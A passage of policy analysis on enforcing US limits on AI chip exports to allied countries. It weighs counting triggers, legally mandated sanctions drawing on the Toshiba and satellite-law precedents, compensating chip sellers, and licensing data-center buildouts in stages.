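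But someone would have to count the chips, and the Toshiba case suggests that officials who disliked the consequences would pressure whoever did. The officials might dispute whether to include chips in storage, or whether an old data center was going to close. An independent agency with access to shipment records would be harder to pressure, though it would still need the ally's help to learn what was running. A trigger could also encourage companies to rush orders through just before a country reached its limit.

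Congress could also impose a legal duty to penalize violations, though much would depend on the wording. In 1988, after the Toshiba affair, Congress required sanctions for certain future violations of CoCom rules. Under the U.S. Code, the duty applies only if the president determines that a violation seriously harmed the strategic balance. A president who did not want to punish an ally's company could decide that the harm was not serious enough.

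The satellite law left much less room for discretion because Congress moved satellites to the State Department's list. Clinton could not move them back, even though he disagreed with the move. But mistakes in such a law are equally hard to correct. If Congress set an AI limit in total processing performance and new chips made that measure misleading, an ally might face penalties for harmless data centers while more dangerous ones stayed within the limit. Congress could reduce this risk by making the limit expire unless it voted to renew it, but each renewal would give companies another chance to defeat it.

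Compensation could weaken commercial opposition. The government could promise to pay the contract price for chips it blocked from export, then resell them to American customers. In the example, it would have to spend $6 billion upfront but would recover most of the money if the shortage continued. If demand had fallen, it could lose billions. The promise would also give sellers less reason to turn away orders they expected Washington to block, so it should exclude orders placed after a country came close to its limit.

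Paying Nvidia would not help the ally. In 1981 the Reagan administration considered offering Europe American coal in place of Soviet gas, but Hardt and Gold note doubts about whether American ports and transport could handle enough of it. Offering the ally computing power in American data centers would face a similar supply problem during a chip shortage, unless Washington had reserved capacity in advance. The ally might also refuse the offer if it had built its own data centers to keep sensitive data at home.

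Approving a buildout in stages would reduce the cost of stopping it. In the example, BIS could have licensed 25,000 chips at a time and checked the country's total before each new shipment. The companies would then have had less reason to put up buildings for all 200,000, and Washington could have acted before any extra chips were running. But staged approval would also delay honest buyers, and a bank might charge more to lend against a data center that could lose its next shipment. Companies would have good reason to lobby for larger stages and quicker checks long before any ally reached its limit.
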